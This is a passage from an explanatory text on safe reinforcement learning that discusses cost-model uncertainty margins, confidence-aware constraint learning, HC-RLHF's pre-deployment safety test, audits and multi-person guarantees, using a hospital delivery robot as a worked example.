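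A larger margin does not always help in practice either. When Gao and colleagues replaced MICE's extra cost with fixed amounts of 3, 5 and 15, the agents earned less reward, and they broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A likely reason is that a constant penalises safe and dangerous states equally, so the agent can't learn from it where the danger is.

Pessimistic estimates make the agent most cautious where the cost model is least certain. For example, a designer can train several cost models on different samples of the data and use their average plus twice their standard deviation. The addition is small in a familiar corridor, where the models agree, but larger in a new wing, where they disagree, so the robot slows down there until it has more data. However, models trained on data from the same biased source will agree and still be wrong. If ten models were trained on readings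 from the same oximeter, their estimates would vary little for a patient whose low oxygen the device can't detect, so the measured uncertainty would be low.

Prinster and colleagues limit how far a new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe. Suppose the robot takes the short route on 20 per cent of trips and a new policy would raise this to 57 per cent. The new policy would take the short route 2.9 times as often, so the designer can estimate its cost from existing records by weighting each short trip by 2.9 and each long trip by about 0.54. The method caps this ratio of new to old frequency and searches for the highest cap that keeps the risk within the limit.

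The method accepts a cap only if every more cautious cap also passes, with an allowance for the limited amount of data. This avoids the winner's curse, because a lucky estimate for one aggressive policy is not enough. The guarantee holds for a finite number of records, under assumptions about the procedure's stability. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. Moderate caution even improved performance in molecule design, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not work. However, the method needs past data with correct measurements of the harm.

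### Choosing a level of confidence

When the cost function is learned from demonstrations, the number of demonstrations affects how much the designer can trust it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. The method then looks for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

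For each run, a neural network outputs a distribution over the probability that the run is acceptable. Earlier methods used the average of this distribution, but this method uses a more cautious value. At 90 per cent confidence, the true probability has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding that value. If the network's estimate rests on the equivalent of ten observations, nine of them favourable, the average is 0.9 but the cautious value is 0.77. With 100 observations in the same proportion, the cautious value rises to about 0.86. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

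The method also shows when there are too few demonstrations. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less reward than the designer needs, the designer can collect more demonstrations and try again.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two driving tasks based on recordings of human drivers. At 70 per cent confidence, fewer than 30 per cent of runs had a violation for four of the five robots. On a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both the violations and the reward.

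They treat a violation rate below 30 per cent as confirmation of the 70 per cent confidence level, but these are different quantities. A constraint that is too loose might lead to violations in every run or in hardly any, depending on whether the agent does what the constraint wrongly allows. The confidence level also covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations. A thousand recordings of porters who pass too close to cleaners would increase the statistical confidence in a constraint that is too loose.

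### A safety test before deployment

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF, the method that trains a language model under a learned limit on harmfulness. Their version, HC-RLHF, works in four steps:

1. It sets aside part of the data for the test.
2. It trains a candidate on the rest, under a stricter constraint than the real one. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit.
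3. It runs the candidate on the data it set aside and calculates an upper bound on the average cost, using Student's t-test.
4. It releases the candidate only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The separate data matter because the training process checks the cost many times and can end up with a candidate that looks safe only on the training data. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of releasing an unsafe model.

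For the hospital robot, suppose the patient's measured cost averages 0.45 over 100 trial deliveries, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.45 + 1.29 × 0.06, or about 0.53, so the robot fails. With the same average and standard deviation over 400 deliveries, the bound would be 0.49 and the robot would pass.

Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials at δ = 0.1 with a small language model. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. Thirty trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 also judged 100 pairs of responses from another model. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 pairs and Safe RLHF's in 29, and it preferred HC-RLHF's for helpfulness in 55 pairs and Safe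 RLHF's in 30.

The extra caution in training did not make the model less helpful, which is a good reason to use such a test. But the test measures safety with the same learned cost used to train the agent. If that cost is half the true harm to the patient, the robot that always takes the short route will pass the test, given enough trial deliveries. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble those in the data, but a hospital's patients change every week.

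Setting the cost limit is another difficulty. Unlike the cost model in Safe RLHF, the one Chittepu and colleagues train learns only from comparisons, which don't determine what level of cost counts as zero. Their test can therefore certify that the average cost is below zero without showing that the responses are acceptable.

### Better questions and separate audits

New measurements can reduce errors in the cost, which margins and tests only work around. Few of these errors change the robot's behaviour, so the designer should ask questions that target the ones that do. For example, asking the patient in the corridor about the short route is more useful than asking the nurse, whose cost could double without changing the policy.

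Yue, Li and Liu apply a similar idea to exploration. One of their algorithms sends the agent wherever new data would most reduce the bound on the error in the inferred cost. The other is restricted to policies that could still be the best, and it clearly outperformed other exploration strategies in their experiments. Their algorithms collect data about the environment and demonstrators rather than people's answers, but the same reasoning applies to choosing which questions to ask people. A designer should still ask some questions at random, because if the model wrongly gives a harm a cost of zero, a method that selects only questions about harms the model rates as important may never select one about that harm.

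An audit compares the measured cost with a second measure, separately for each person or group. The second measure has to be independent of the first, as illness was measured independently of spending, and airflow independently of oxygen. The audit sample can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the health-spending problem and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data and evenly divided by race, was enough to identify the outcome measure that minimised the bias.

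Auditing one person is harder than auditing a group. Suppose a patient's true average cost is 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the cost of single deliveries varies with a standard deviation of 0.6. An audit needs about 140 deliveries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A patient who stays three days may not receive that many, so the hospital has to pool data from similar patients. Pooling can hide a patient whose harm differs from that of the others, so individual complaints are worth investigating even when the group's average looks right.

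### Guarantees for many people at once

A test at 95 per cent confidence is wrong for any one person at most one time in 20, but a hospital with 20 people on a ward wants all 20 limits to hold at once. If each limit holds with a probability of exactly 95 per cent and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

The standard correction divides the permitted chance of error equally among the people. To be 95 per cent sure that all 20 limits are met, the designer tests each at 99.75 per cent confidence. With normally distributed errors, each margin becomes 71 per cent wider, or the designer needs almost three times as much data per person to keep the original margin. If the patient's estimated cost has a standard error of 0.06, the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.17. The robot's share of short trips then falls from 43 to 33 per cent and its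 reward from 8.29 to 7.99.

This correction is valid whether or not the errors are independent, but it can be more cautious than necessary. If all 20 estimates depend on one sensor, they may all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of any failure could be as low as 5 per cent without a correction. But when that sensor fails, nobody on the ward has the protection their budget is meant to provide.

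The main objection to all these safeguards is that caution towards everyone can leave the robot with nothing it may do. This can happen with only two patients. With accurate costs, the constraint for the patient in the corridor limits short trips to 57 per cent, and the constraint for the patient waiting for medicine requires at least 25 per cent. A margin of 0.1 for both patients lowers the maximum to 43 per cent and raises the minimum to 50 per cent, so no policy can satisfy both constraints. In this example, any equal margin above about 0.08 has the same result.

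HC-RLHF counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome, and the developer can go back to the earlier model. But a robot that stays in the pharmacy is not safe for a patient who needs a painkiller. The hospital therefore needs a fallback that delivers the medicine, such as a porter, and must include the fallback's risks in the comparison.

The objection is strong against giving everyone the same margin at the same high confidence, but weaker against caution in general, because a margin does no harm unless it makes someone's budget bind. When two margins conflict, the hospital can first collect more data on those two patients, which narrows both margins without weakening either limit. It can also require high confidence for injuries and accept lower confidence for nuisances. If the limits conflict even when the costs are accurate, better measurement won't help, and the hospital has to decide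 openly whose budget to relax.
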